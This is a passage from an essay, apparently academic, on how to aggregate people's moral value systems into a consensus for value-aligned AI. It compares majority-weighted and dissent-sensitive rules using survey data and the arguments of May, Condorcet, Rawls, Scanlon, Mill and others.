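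A country average also hides the country's own dissenters. In Georgia 6% of people do not call religion important, and in Czechia 22% do call it important. A high p applied to countries gives the most influence to the majorities in those two places, while the dissenters can only slightly moderate their country's average. A rule that is sensitive to dissent between countries can therefore strengthen majorities within them. Countries may still be the right unit for a treaty, which each government has to accept, but they are harder to justify as the unit for a machine that is supposed to reflect the values of Europeans.

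Trevorrow and Ajmeri later compared the two units in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, using the 2016 round of the European Social Survey, a different survey programme. They took country averages on the importance of tradition, the importance of having a good time and support for an EU-wide social benefit scheme. Then they calculated a consensus in five ways and counted how many countries were closest to each. The p = 2.5 consensus was closest to ten countries, p = 2.2 to seven, p = 1 to four and p = 10, their stand-in for infinity, to one. The remaining country was closest to the consensus from a method that combines several values of p.

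They report a similar pattern when they treat individual respondents, rather than countries, as the members. This is some evidence in favour of moderate values of p, but the five candidates compared were nearly identical, with a preference for tradition between 0.35 and 0.37 in each. The comparison also tested which p comes closest to the most members, not whether the consensus changes when people replace countries.

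### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used the same two data sources to test their method of forming separate group agreements. Each member has two tolerances, one for judgements and one for the importance of values. Two members are linked if their value systems are close enough for the less tolerant of the two. In each round, every member moves a little towards the members they are linked to and a little back towards their own original view. Links break when members drift too far apart, and new ones form when members come close enough. The pull of the original view fades over time, so the members of each connected group end up with the same value system.

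The method is decentralised because members exchange views directly and no central authority has to collect them. In the experiments, though, every member could find every other one. Without data on how far people were willing to compromise, the researchers gave everyone the same tolerances, based on the distances between pairs of members. The lowest tolerance was the distance that a quarter of all pairs fall below. The table shows how many groups formed.

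| Tolerance set at | Dutch residents (876) | European countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 groups | 11 groups |
| Median distance | 8 groups | 2 groups |
| Third quartile | 3 groups | 1 group |
| Largest distance | 1 group | not run |

The groups reveal disagreements that a single consensus hides. With eight Dutch groups, becoming a major energy supplier is the best option for one group and the worst for another. With two European groups, one contains most of Eastern Europe plus Italy and Portugal, and the other is mainly Western European. Under religiosity, the agreed rating of same-sex parents is −0.62 in one group and 0.11 in the other. The paper attributes the higher ratings to the more religious group, but this must be a mix-up, since the country figures show much lower ratings in the East. The equal-weight mean of all countries is −0.224, and only Hungary, Slovenia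 and Italy are within 0.1 of it.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that members' utilities improve substantially compared with the single consensus at p = 1 or infinity. Some improvement is close to guaranteed, because they measure utility by how close the agreement is to a member's own view, and smaller groups of similar people can agree on something closer to each member's view. If every resident formed a group of one, utility would be perfect but there would be no agreement between people. The Dutch result at the lowest tolerance is partly like this, with one large group and many small ones, many of which contain a single person.

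The utility formula also gives more weight to members who strongly prefer one value over the other. It divides a member's distance on each value by one minus the importance they give that value, then squares the result. Across religiosity and permissiveness, Georgia at 0.94 therefore counts about 35 times as much as a country at 0.5. If all 34 countries form one group and its agreement maximises total utility, as described in the paper, the group's preference for religiosity is about 0.7. This is closer to Georgia's than the 0.58 at p = infinity, even though the method has no parameter for dissent.

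An agreement at 0.7 would also be almost 0.5 away from Czechia, although the tolerance at the third quartile is only about 0.37 on the same scale. The method compares members' current positions with one another but never checks the final agreement against their original views, so a chain of members, each close enough to the next, can pull those at its ends beyond their tolerance. Adding that check would fix this but produce more groups.

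*Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) makes a more cautious case for grouping. It suggests sorting people by how they interpret a value when their interpretations conflict. It also proposes judging a consensus by its decisions, which should differ as little as possible from those that each person's own value system would produce. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their tolerances serve this purpose, but the tolerances limit the distance between value systems, and a small distance can still change a decision. In the European data, a shift of 0.026 reversed the order of two values.

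Dividing a population into more groups represents the members of each group better but leaves the population with more answers. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) separately measures how well each group's value system represents its members and how distinct the groups' value systems are. The second measure discourages splitting people into groups that hardly differ. A follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also assigns people to groups with different priorities, but has all groups interpret each value the same way. That would fit the European data badly, because the countries disagree about what each value implies for divorce and same-sex parents as well as about which value comes first.

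Having several answers causes few problems when each group can act on its own. A chatbot can present more than one view, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas if each area has a dominant group. But their data do not show whether people with similar values live near one another, and some options, such as making the municipality a major energy supplier, apply to everyone or to no one.

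If a single decision is needed, someone still has to combine the groups' agreements. In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed, as a next step, finding a consensus for each community and then aggregating the communities. This second step requires choosing p and the weights again, for fewer members with larger gaps between them. For the two European groups and the judgement of same-sex parents under religiosity, p = 1 would select the agreement of whichever group has more weight, either −0.62 or 0.11. With p = ∞, the result would be −0.26, whatever the size of the groups.

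## Why should the majority's judgement prevail?

Defenders of majority-weighted rules appeal to fairness, the evidence that many people's judgements provide, welfare, and the difficulty of cheating. These appeals rest on different assumptions, and some of the arguments support other rules just as well.

### An equal say

For a choice between two options, majority voting has a strong claim to be the only fair rule. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952), the mathematician Kenneth May studied rules that turn votes for, against or indifferent into a group decision for, against or tied. He proved that simple majority decision, which follows the side with more votes and ignores indifferent voters, is the only rule that meets four conditions:

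- Decisiveness: every set of votes leads to exactly one result.
- Anonymity: if two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or winning and one person moves towards it, it wins.

The proof starts with an equal number of votes on each side. Reversing every vote leaves those numbers unchanged, so anonymity requires the same result, but neutrality requires the opposite one, and only a tie satisfies both. Positive responsiveness then means that one more vote for either side makes that side win, and further votes keep it winning. *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen, 2009) lists rules that each break only one condition. Counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity, a two-thirds requirement breaks neutrality, and a unanimity requirement breaks positive responsiveness.

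Anonymity is plainly egalitarian, but neutrality is harder to defend on egalitarian grounds, because a rule that violates it, such as a two-thirds requirement, favours the status quo over new proposals rather than one person over another. Christiano (1990) answers in *Political Equality* that people also take part as authors of proposals, so a rule biased towards the status quo puts those who want change at a disadvantage. Peter Singer, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy, argues that people who insist on different shared arrangements each claim, in effect, to be dictator over them. He sees equal votes as a compromise in which everyone gives up the same amount.

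May's theorem applies to votes of −1, 0 or 1, which don't record how strongly people feel. On such votes, the consensus falls on the majority's side of zero for every p between 1 and infinity. The median can be 0 even when one side has more votes, because it treats indifference as a vote for the middle. If two people vote 1, one votes −1 and four are indifferent, the majority decision is 1 but the median is 0. The midrange is 0 whenever each side has at least one vote, even if one side has a thousand. May's conditions therefore exclude the midrange, and the median too when some people are indifferent, but they give no reason to prefer p = 1.1 to p = 10.

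The theorem also covers only two options. May thought that a group could choose among more options by comparing them in pairs. Kenneth Arrow objected, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that this works only if the pairwise results form a consistent order. He added that many voting methods meet May's conditions when there are more than two options. When the results form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, a committee that votes on one pair at a time will end up with whichever option enters the voting last. Christiano points out that whoever sets the order can then choose the winner, and that voting on the order raises the same problem.

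Majority voting avoids cycles when judgements lie on a line and everyone prefers results closer to their own view. The median then never loses a majority vote to another number. At least half the group is at or below the median, and all of those people prefer it to any higher number. The same reasoning applies in reverse to lower numbers. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Duncan Black established this link between majority voting and the median in 1948. The link is a better argument for p = 1 than May's theorem, though majority voting still counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

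### Evidence about what is right

A majority might also deserve trust because it is likely to be right. Suppose that one of two answers is correct and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states that the majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters (for odd numbers) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If that probability falls to 0.4, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

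Independence is the weakest assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even people who vote in secret share evidence, concepts and habits of thought, which lead them to make the same mistakes. Suppose that voters are right with probability 0.7 on three quarters of moral questions, while a shared prejudice lowers this to 0.3 on the rest. Each voter is then right 60% of the time. The majority of 101 voters is right only 75% of the time, and a million voters would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong on the questions affected by the prejudice.

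The theorem also applies only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Some philosophers deny that moral questions have one. The encyclopedia entry replies that the theorem does not require moral facts independent of human beings, since a standard that a society has already constructed is enough. That reply is sound, but it doesn't help if the aggregation itself is supposed to create the standard, because a consensus cannot be evidence for a standard that did not exist before it.

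The philosopher Michael Morreau proved a version for graded judgements in 2021. The median of many independent grades approaches the true grade if each voter has less than a 50% chance of grading too high and less than a 50% chance of grading too low. For example, voters meet this condition if they give the right grade only 30% of the time, go too high 45% of the time and go too low 25% of the time. For the mean to approach the true grade, errors must instead cancel out on average.

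Which p gives the best estimate depends on how the errors are distributed. If the probability of an error of size r is proportional to e^(−|r|ᵖ), the consensus at that p is the answer that makes the observed judgements most likely, because multiplying the probabilities of independent errors adds up their |r|ᵖ terms, and the consensus minimises that total. The median therefore suits errors that are occasionally very large, the mean suits errors that follow a bell curve, and the midrange suits errors that are equally likely up to a fixed limit. Nobody knows which of these distributions, if any, describes moral errors.

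Treating votes as evidence of the right answer can also conflict with giving everyone an equal say. If some voters are more reliable than others, the most accurate rule gives the reliable ones more weight and gives negative weight to anyone who is wrong more often than right. The philosopher David Estlund objects that nobody can identify the reliable voters beyond reasonable doubt, so those who lost influence could fairly complain. His objection is a good reason to keep equal weights, but it is based on fairness rather than accuracy.

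If the jury theorem is taken at face value, dissenters would have to change their minds. If 101 voters who are each right with probability 0.6 split 60 to 41, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the majority's answer is over 2,000 times as likely to be right as the minority's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on democracy objects that this requires "obedience of thought" as well as of action. If the majority prevails because everyone should have an equal say, the losers only have to comply, because ignoring the decision would claim a greater say than everyone else has. Fairness may therefore justify a machine that acts on the majority's judgement, but not one that tells its users the judgement is correct.

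### Serving the most people

The "utilitarian" case for the median makes the demanding assumption that each unit of distance reduces everyone's welfare by the same amount. Suppose that 100 residents judge late-night concerts in their square, where 0 means a ban and 1 means full permission. Sixty answer 1 and forty answer 0, so the median is 1. Under a ban, each of the sixty would lose an evening out, worth 1 unit of welfare, while under permission each of the forty would lose a night's sleep, worth 3 units. The total loss is 120 units under permission and 60 under a ban, so the minority's preferred outcome has the higher total utility.

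One could repair the median by weighting each person by how much worse off each unit of distance makes them. The weighted median here is 0, but the rule no longer follows "one person, one vote".

A large majority is still a reasonable guide to total welfare. With a 60 to 40 split, the minority needs to care, on average, just over 1.5 times as much as the majority to outweigh it, but with a 90 to 10 split it needs to care more than nine times as much. If people on the two sides feel equally strongly on average, the larger side has more at stake. That assumption is least plausible in disputes where people ask for protection from majorities, such as those over a small group's religion or language.

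An official also cannot infer intensity from the answers, because both groups of residents answered at an end of the scale although their losses were very different. Rankings do not solve the problem either, because the organiser's choice of points determines how much voters are assumed to care about each step in the ranking. The Borda count scores an option by how many others it beats, summed over all voters, which treats every step as equally important. Christiano describes five voters, three of whom rank the options x, z, y and two z, y, x. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the places, which gives the same order as the Borda count, z beats x by 12 to 11. With 5, 2 and 1 points, x wins by 17 to 16.

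### No reward for exaggeration

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their view. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if three or more results are possible and people may rank them in any order, every strategyproof rule that does not use chance always gives the same person their favourite. The theorem does not apply to judgements on a line if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one best point and likes results less the further they lie from it on either side.

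Suppose that five people judge an act at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows what happens if the first person exaggerates.

| Rule | Everyone is honest | The person at 0 reports −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Midrange | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Exaggeration brings the mean closer to this person's real view. The midrange overshoots, but a report of −0.8 would put it at exactly 0. The person can change the median only by reporting more than 0.4, which moves it further from 0.

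A strategyproof rule need not side with the majority. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask people only for their best point. He proved that if such a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks a result when another would suit everyone better, it takes the median of people's answers and some fixed ballots. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call these ballots phantom voters. For ten people on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule adds nine of them. If the designer places them at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and nine people answer 1 while one answers 0, the result is 0.9, the same as the mean. If the designer places all nine at 0, the rule is still strategyproof, but it returns the lowest of the ten answers, which gives any single objector a veto.

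Among rules that minimise a distance, the case for p = 1 is much stronger. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, wanted to learn how a conference's reviewers as a whole turn scores for criteria such as novelty into an overall recommendation. Their formula has two exponents. The first, p, combines each reviewer's residuals across papers, and the second, q, combines the reviewers. The formula for value systems behind the European results is the special case in which the two are equal. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that only p = q = 1 meets three conditions:

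- Consensus: if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, the result agrees with them.
- Efficiency: if one paper's recommendations, sorted by size, are at least as high as another's at every place, its result is at least as high too.
- Strategyproofness: no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own recommendations by misreporting them.

Strategyproofness fails for every q above 1. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, the result is 0.5, but the first reviewer can raise it to 1 by reporting 2. With q = 1 and p between 1 and infinity, efficiency fails. At p = 2, for example, if three reviewers give one paper 2, 0 and 0 and another 0, 1 and 0, the first paper gets 0.25 and the second gets 0.30, even though the first has the better set of recommendations. With q = 1 and p = infinity, consensus fails. If two reviewers give one paper 0 and 2 but agree on 1 for another, the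 second paper's result can be anything from 0 to 2 without increasing the total loss, and the study's tie-breaking rule selects 0.5 instead of the agreed 1.

For value systems, the failure of strategyproofness matters most, because it affects every p above 1. The proof assumes that all reviewers rate every paper and agree on its scores for the criteria. The theorem compares only rules within this family, which excludes most of Moulin's rules. In a test on 9,197 reviews from a 2017 AI conference, the conference had accepted 79.2% of the papers that the p = q = 1 method selected. When Noothigattu and colleagues tried values from 1 to 3, changing q affected the selection more than changing p.

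Even at p = 1, reporting honestly is the best strategy only for people who want each item of the consensus to be close to their own view. In List and Pettit's example, a majority accepts each of three reasons for giving up a pay rise that all three workers want to keep. One worker believes that the danger is serious but that the guard would not work. If he falsely denied the danger, a majority would deny it, and the workers would keep the pay rise. Someone who cares about what a machine will do, and not about the value system behind it, has the same incentive to misreport.

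### People who lose every time

May's conditions apply to one vote at a time, so they don't take into account who lost the previous one. Suppose 100 people hold 100 votes, each of which splits 60 to 40. If membership of the majority rotates evenly, everyone wins 60 times. If the same people always vote together, 60 people win every vote and 40 win none. The 40 are a persistent minority, a problem that the entry on democracy associates especially with indigenous peoples in developed societies. This differs from the tyranny of the majority because the majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well, but the two groups never agree on what good treatment is.

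This is the most serious objection to the argument from equal say, because it appeals to the same value. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano bases democracy on public equality, the principle that people must be able to see that society treats them as equals. Members of a group that is always outvoted cannot see this, so he concludes that persistent minorities weaken a democracy's authority. Abizadeh goes further in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021). He argues that people with equal votes can still have unequal power, because members of a large bloc benefit from its numbers. On his view, real equality therefore sometimes requires formally unequal institutions such as federalism.

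One reply is that majorities change. The political scientist Robert Dahl described democracy as rule by shifting coalitions of minorities, who bargain over the issues that each cares about most. Christiano shows how this can work with five voters and two issues, which could be whether to allow smoking and the radio in a train compartment. If everyone votes honestly, both are allowed by three votes to two. But one passenger likes the radio and hates smoke, while another likes to smoke and hates the radio. If these two trade votes, each giving up what they like to ban what they hate, smoking and the radio are both banned and the two are better off. Under the preferences Christiano gives the voters, however, the trade leaves the other three worse off, and he stresses that such deals favour people who have more information and are better at building coalitions.

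Aggregation rules for value systems do not allow such deals, because they collect everyone's judgements separately and combine them in one step. A machine may then apply the result to thousands of cases, so a group that lost once loses in all of them. The reply that coalitions change is therefore much weaker for machines than for parliaments.

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that democracies must put some rights out of the majority's reach, but warn that other limits on majority rule protect powerful minorities rather than vulnerable ones. Their follow-up, *Guarding Against Minority Rule* (2026), objects to arrangements that let a partisan minority repeatedly block or govern the majority, such as extreme differences in the number of voters per legislative seat.

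### Majorities later judged wrong

Majorities have also supported slavery and the exclusion of women from voting. The jury theorem does not justify deferring to the majority in these cases, because a prejudice that most voters share is the kind of common cause that makes large groups unreliable.

In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), Christiano argues that public equality justifies both majority decisions and their limits, so a decision that knowingly violates core democratic or liberal rights has no authority. The alternative view is that such a decision keeps some authority, which the violated right may outweigh. Christiano replies that a legislature could then bar one innocent citizen from an election or two, since the harm to one person might not outweigh the authority of a decision that everyone else had made democratically. He thinks courts may strike down laws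 that violate these rights if they reliably catch real violations and leave other laws alone, but he is not sure that American courts do.

In an aggregation rule, such a right would constrain the consensus and could be combined with any value of p. It helps only if whoever draws up the list of rights does not share the majority's prejudice. Christiano limits the list to democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum, partly because a longer list would be too controversial for everyone to recognise it as equal treatment.

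Raising p would be a poor substitute for these rights. It would have moved a consensus on slavery towards the abolitionists while they were few, but also back towards the defenders of slavery once they became the minority.

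## Why should distant views count for more than their numbers?

A majority can repeatedly outvote the same people, and can be wrong when it does, but neither fact shows that a consensus should move towards the people furthest from it. The usual argument for doing so appeals to Rawls. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result at p = infinity the "point of maximum fairness" because they treat the member furthest from the majority's solution as the worst-off member of society in Rawls's sense.

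### Rawls on the worst-off

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties, then accept inequalities of wealth and authority only if these benefited the least advantaged. This last condition is a maximin rule, which compares social positions by their share of primary goods, the things people need whatever their plans, such as rights, opportunities and income.

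Distance between opinions is a poor substitute for a comparison of primary goods. Suppose that nine tenants judge a law requiring landlords to repair the heating at 0.8, and their landlord judges it at −1. The midrange is −0.1, so the group rejects the law. But the landlord, whose view is the most distant, is also the richest member, so a comparison of primary goods would favour the tenants.

Rawls handles moral disagreement by giving everyone the same liberty rather than by averaging their views. The people behind the veil know they have moral convictions but not which ones, and they agree that the principles they choose will override those convictions in a conflict. The principles then settle disputes between moralities much as they settle disputes between religions. A fair arrangement for people who worship on Friday and people who worship on Sunday lets each group keep its day instead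 of moving everyone to Saturday. In his later work, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different but reasonable outlooks accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons.

Rawls also answers the complaint that majority rule ignores how strongly a minority feels. He says strength of feeling should not count when justice is at stake. A bill of rights that would protect freedom of conscience should stand however deeply people oppose it, and their outrage matters only to what is politically feasible. He supports limits on majorities, such as judicial review, but justifies them by the greater security they give to everyone's other liberties.

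Someone could apply the veil to opinions by asking which aggregation rule people would choose if they didn't know which opinion they held. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average utility, an argument that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon examines in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*. For opinions, that means the median or the mean, depending on how quickly utility falls with distance from the consensus. Only someone who ignored the odds and considered just the worst case would choose the midrange. Such caution makes sense when the worst case is slavery or destitution, but disagreeing with a consensus is rarely that bad. How people choose in experiments that simulate the veil is a separate question.

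### Is being outvoted a complaint?

Scanlon's own theory looks more favourable to the lone dissenter. He holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Whether a rejection is reasonable depends on comparing burdens, so it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden others much more. Since each person can object on their own behalf, one person's acute suffering can be enough to reject a principle that brings tiny benefits to a great many people.

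If a person's complaint against a consensus were simply its distance from their own view, minimising the largest complaint would give the midrange. But Scanlon does not measure complaints that way. He denies that a desire's moral weight is proportional to its strength. In his view, the weight depends on whether the desire reflects an interest that others could not reasonably refuse to recognise. He adds that a justification can be adequate even if some people refuse to accept it.

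Someone who rates parenting by same-sex couples at −1 is far from a permissive consensus, but he has a much weaker complaint against it than the couples would have against a ban. If the law permits such parenting, he has to live among people whose conduct he condemns, whereas a ban would take away the couples' chance to raise children.

People can also have grounds for complaint without holding a distant view. Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, not what they would accept, because unusually self-sacrificing people may accept severe hardships that others could have spared them. A principle that imposes such hardships remains doubtful even if the people who suffer them agree to it and so have a residual of zero in a survey. Scanlon also allows a trustee to object on behalf of beings that cannot agree to anything, and he suggests that the capacity to feel pain helps to explain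 why we owe them justification. Infants and animals can therefore have complaints, even though they cannot answer a survey.

People who are outvoted sometimes have no grounds for complaint. Scanlon expects several sets of principles to pass his test, such as different ways of assigning responsibility to care for others, and says that convention then has to establish one. If all the options are acceptable, a vote seems a fair way to choose.

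Outvoted people have more to object to if they lose every time, or if the decision forces them to act against their conscience. Even then, moving the consensus may be the wrong remedy. Suppose a country votes for two years of military service and a pacifist wants none. A rule with a high p might shorten service to one year for everybody, but the pacifist would still have to serve. An exemption would address her complaint without changing the majority's decision.

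Comparing complaints can also conflict with maximin. Suppose one policy gives Ana a welfare of 40 and Ben 45, while another gives Ana 80 and Ben 39. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst-off person has 40 rather than 39. A comparison of losses favours the second, since Ana would lose 40 under the first policy and Ben only 6 under the second. To apply either test, an official needs to know how the policies affect Ana and Ben, and their opinions of the policies are at best some evidence of those effects.

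### Hearing dissent and averaging it in

Mill's defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859) concerns truth rather than burdens. An unpopular opinion may be right or contain part of the truth. Even if it is false, people who have to answer it will understand their own view better. These are reasons to let dissenters speak and to consider what they say, which is different from moving the result towards them.

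Suppose one of ten people judges an act at −1 because she thinks she has noticed a harm that the other nine overlooked. If they listen and find that she is right, they will change their answers, and the median will move to hers. They have no reason to compromise if they find that she is mistaken. The midrange moves by the same amount whether she is right or wrong, before anyone has examined her reason.

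Mill's point about partial truths seems closer to averaging, since it implies that both sides may have something to contribute. But each side usually contributes a consideration rather than a position on a scale. An opponent of a dam may be right that it would flood a village and wrong that the region does not need the electricity. A compromise halfway between building the dam and not building it would help nobody, but the group could learn from her by building it elsewhere.

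Mill proposed giving extra votes to people with more education and better judgement, as Rawls reports, regardless of how far their views were from everyone else's. The extra votes were meant to let them stop the uneducated from legislating in their own class interest, but not to let them do the same themselves. Mill also supported proportional representation, which gives a minority seats according to its numbers and a place in the assembly to argue its case. A developer who wanted to follow Mill would collect people's reasons along with their judgements and let everyone revise their answers before combining them. Choosing p comes after that step and cannot replace it.

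### Interests and moral views

Rawls and Scanlon compare how people's lives go, while the p formula compares how far people's moral views lie from a result. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, explains why these two kinds of comparison differ. People routinely compare well-being. For example, they can say that curing Ron's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a larger television would, or that a healthy man with a job and a loving family is better off than one who is poor, depressed and alone.

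Adler finds nothing similar for moral views. Suppose Phyllis believes in animal rights and Francine does not. It would be strange to say that regulating factory farms makes Phyllis "morally better off" than Francine. The regulation is supposed to help the animals, as Phyllis herself would say. Adler also thinks morality only ranks things as better or worse, without degrees. This goes too far, because people readily say murder is much worse than theft. His doubt about comparing moral satisfaction between people is more convincing, and it counts against every value of p. The formula treats a residual of 0.5 as the same amount of disagreement whoever has it, although two people may use the scale quite differently.

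What would a rule look like without such comparisons? Adler considers a theory on which moral facts depend on the preferences of ideal advisors, who are rational, well informed and impartial but may still disagree. He imposes four conditions:

- If every advisor strictly prefers one option to another, it is better.
- If every advisor finds one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good.
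- All advisors count equally.
- The ranking of two options depends only on how the advisors rank those two.

He proves that only one rule satisfies all four if there are at least three options and the advisors may disagree in any way. Under this "Unanimity Rule", an option is at least as good as another only if every advisor agrees that it is. When one advisor strictly prefers the first option and another strictly prefers the second, neither is better, and they are not equally good. A lone dissenter can therefore block a verdict but cannot shift it.

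Majority voting is again possible if disagreement is limited, for instance when an odd number of advisors have single-peaked preferences. But if the same rule must also work when disagreement is unlimited, the result is again the Unanimity Rule. Adler admits that this rule may fail to reach a verdict too often, which would be a reason to drop the fourth condition and consider methods such as the Borda count. The theorem shows that a rule can give dissent great weight without requiring compromise, but because it is about idealised advisors, it does not show how to combine survey answers.

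George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, develop a related idea for people's actual statements. When stakeholders conflict, the "middle ground" contains only statements that follow from what at least one stakeholder said and do not contradict any single statement by anyone. In one example, two people disagree about whom to save in a car accident. One would save one adult and four children rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and the other would do the opposite. Both might accept that the first group is at least as important to save as the second group without its dogs, since the person who chose the second group may have cared mainly about the dogs.

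A middle ground does not always exist, and there can be several that contradict one another. George and Ozaki also concede that a middle ground may not be enough to make a decision. This is a serious limitation for a machine that has to act, because leaving a question open can amount to choosing whatever happens by default.

### Egalitarian rules and majority rules

Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2023), in *Egalitarian judgment aggregation*, take the opposite approach and treat distance as dissatisfaction. In their model, people answer logically connected yes-or-no questions, and a person's distance from the collective answer is the number of questions on which they differ from it. They define two egalitarian properties, maximin and equity. Maximin requires a permitted answer that makes the largest distance as small as possible, while equity requires one that minimises the difference between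 the largest and smallest distances.

A rule that adopts the majority's answers whenever they are consistent cannot have either property. Suppose a committee votes on two claims and on whether both are true. One member accepts only the first claim, and two members accept only the second. The majority's answers match those two members' answers and are at a distance of 2 from the first member's. Maximin requires rejecting both claims, because everyone is then at a distance of 1, and it would still require this if a thousand more members accepted only the second claim.

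The two egalitarian properties also conflict with each other. In the proof, two people answer four questions with 1110 and 0111, and the only other permitted answer is 0000. Maximin selects one of the two people's own answers, which leaves one person at a distance of 0 and the other at 2. Equity selects 0000, which makes them equal by leaving both worse off, at a distance of 3. Botan and colleagues think this can be sensible for a kindergarten teacher who wants to prevent envy, even if she ends up buying toys that no child really likes. It is much harder to see why a moral consensus should move further from everyone just to make the distances equal.

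Another of their examples better supports dissent-sensitive rules. A student union is buying paintings for its office. Most members love pop art, but a few would hate a room full of it. The burden on those few would be having to look at paintings they detest, so their opinions are good evidence of how badly they would fare. The same is true of many decisions about noise, food or shared space, but less often of moral judgements, which tend to be about how other people should live or be treated.

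Egalitarian rules also give people reasons to lie. Botan and colleagues prove that no rule satisfying maximin or equity is strategyproof. Suppose the permitted answers are 0000, 1000, 1100 and 1111. If one person honestly reports 1100 and another reports 0000, both properties require 1000. By reporting 1111 instead, the first person changes the result to 1100, their true view. But under maximin, nobody can gain by abstaining or by reporting the exact opposite of their view. Both tactics can work under equity, which is a good reason to prefer maximin of the two.

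### When the outlier is cruel, dishonest or alone

A distant member may be privileged, like the landlord, or cruel. Suppose 99 people rate beating a child as punishment at −0.9 and one person rates it at 1. The table gives the consensus.

| p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 5 | p = 10 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.73 | −0.44 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

When the formula's parameter is infinite, the result is mild group approval of beating children. The formula treats the lone supporter of beating the same way it would treat a lone opponent in a group that approves of it.

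The midrange also rewards exaggeration. In a group with honest views on both sides of zero, the most positive member gains by reporting 1 while the midrange is below their real view, and the most negative member gains by reporting −1 while it is above theirs. Once both have done so, the midrange is 0 whatever anybody believes, so the result depends only on where the scale's designer put its centre.

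The outlier may also be one person, or a small country, as Georgia and Czechia were in the European data. Scanlon's theory faces a similar problem. If complaints are compared one at a time, a loss to one person ties with an equal loss to each of a thousand others, though many people think the thousand should prevail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism has a section on whether the theory can avoid adding complaints together. The problem is worse for opinions, because the midrange produces a tie even when the lone outlier has nothing to lose.

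### What the remedies cost

An obvious remedy is to admit only reasonable views, but the more a rule responds to distant views, the more power this gives to whoever screens them. For an official who uses a dissent-sensitive rule, deciding which views are reasonable may matter more than anything else. In the group of ten from the start, excluding the lone objector as unreasonable leaves the median at 0.6 but moves the midrange from −0.2 to 0.5, which turns disapproval into approval.

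It is also hard to find a standard of the right strength. Adler contrasts two accounts of rationality. The purely formal one requires only that preferences be coherent, so it would let the cruel outlier in. On this account, to use David Hume's example, someone could rationally prefer the destruction of the world to scratching a finger. On the philosopher Michael Smith's account, fully rational people share the same desires by definition, which would leave no disagreement to aggregate. Requiring impartiality falls between the two, but no one can tell from a survey answer whether the person who gave it was impartial.

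If the majority decides what is reasonable, it can exclude the dissenters whom Mill most wanted people to hear. Rawls offers a narrower test for intolerant groups. They have no right to complain when others refuse to tolerate them, but others should restrict their freedom only if they sincerely and reasonably believe that both their own security and the institutions of liberty are in danger. This keeps the majority from silencing people merely for being wrong. But the test only covers restrictions on liberty, and it would often leave the man who approves of beating children free to speak. A stricter test seems justified for deciding whether his opinion should influence the consensus, though someone still has to write and apply it.

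Capping each member's influence avoids judging what they believe. An official could let a member's influence grow with their distance from the consensus, as it does for the mean, but only up to a distance of 0.3. In the group of ten, this gives a consensus of 0.52 instead of the ordinary mean of 0.4. Botan and colleagues mention another method, by Brams and colleagues, that weights each set of answers by how close it is to the others.

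Both methods reduce the influence of cruel or dishonest outliers, but they also reduce the influence of people with unusual needs. If one wheelchair user rates a ramp at 1 and nine other residents rate it at 0, the mean is 0.1 and the capped result is 0.03. A cap makes a rule less sensitive to everyone's dissent, including that of the people the official may have wanted the rule to help.

A third remedy gives extra influence only to objections that enough people share. Some veto rules do this by letting larger groups exclude more options. A shared objection is less likely to be a mistake or one person's whim, and manipulation is harder because people have to coordinate. But this remedy gives up the idea that made Scanlon's theory attractive, that a serious burden on one person counts even if nobody else bears it. It also fails to separate need from privilege. If an objection required two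 supporters, two landlords would get extra influence but a village's only wheelchair user would not. To distinguish need from privilege, an official has to find out what each objector stands to lose.

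## Which compromise do people themselves judge fair?

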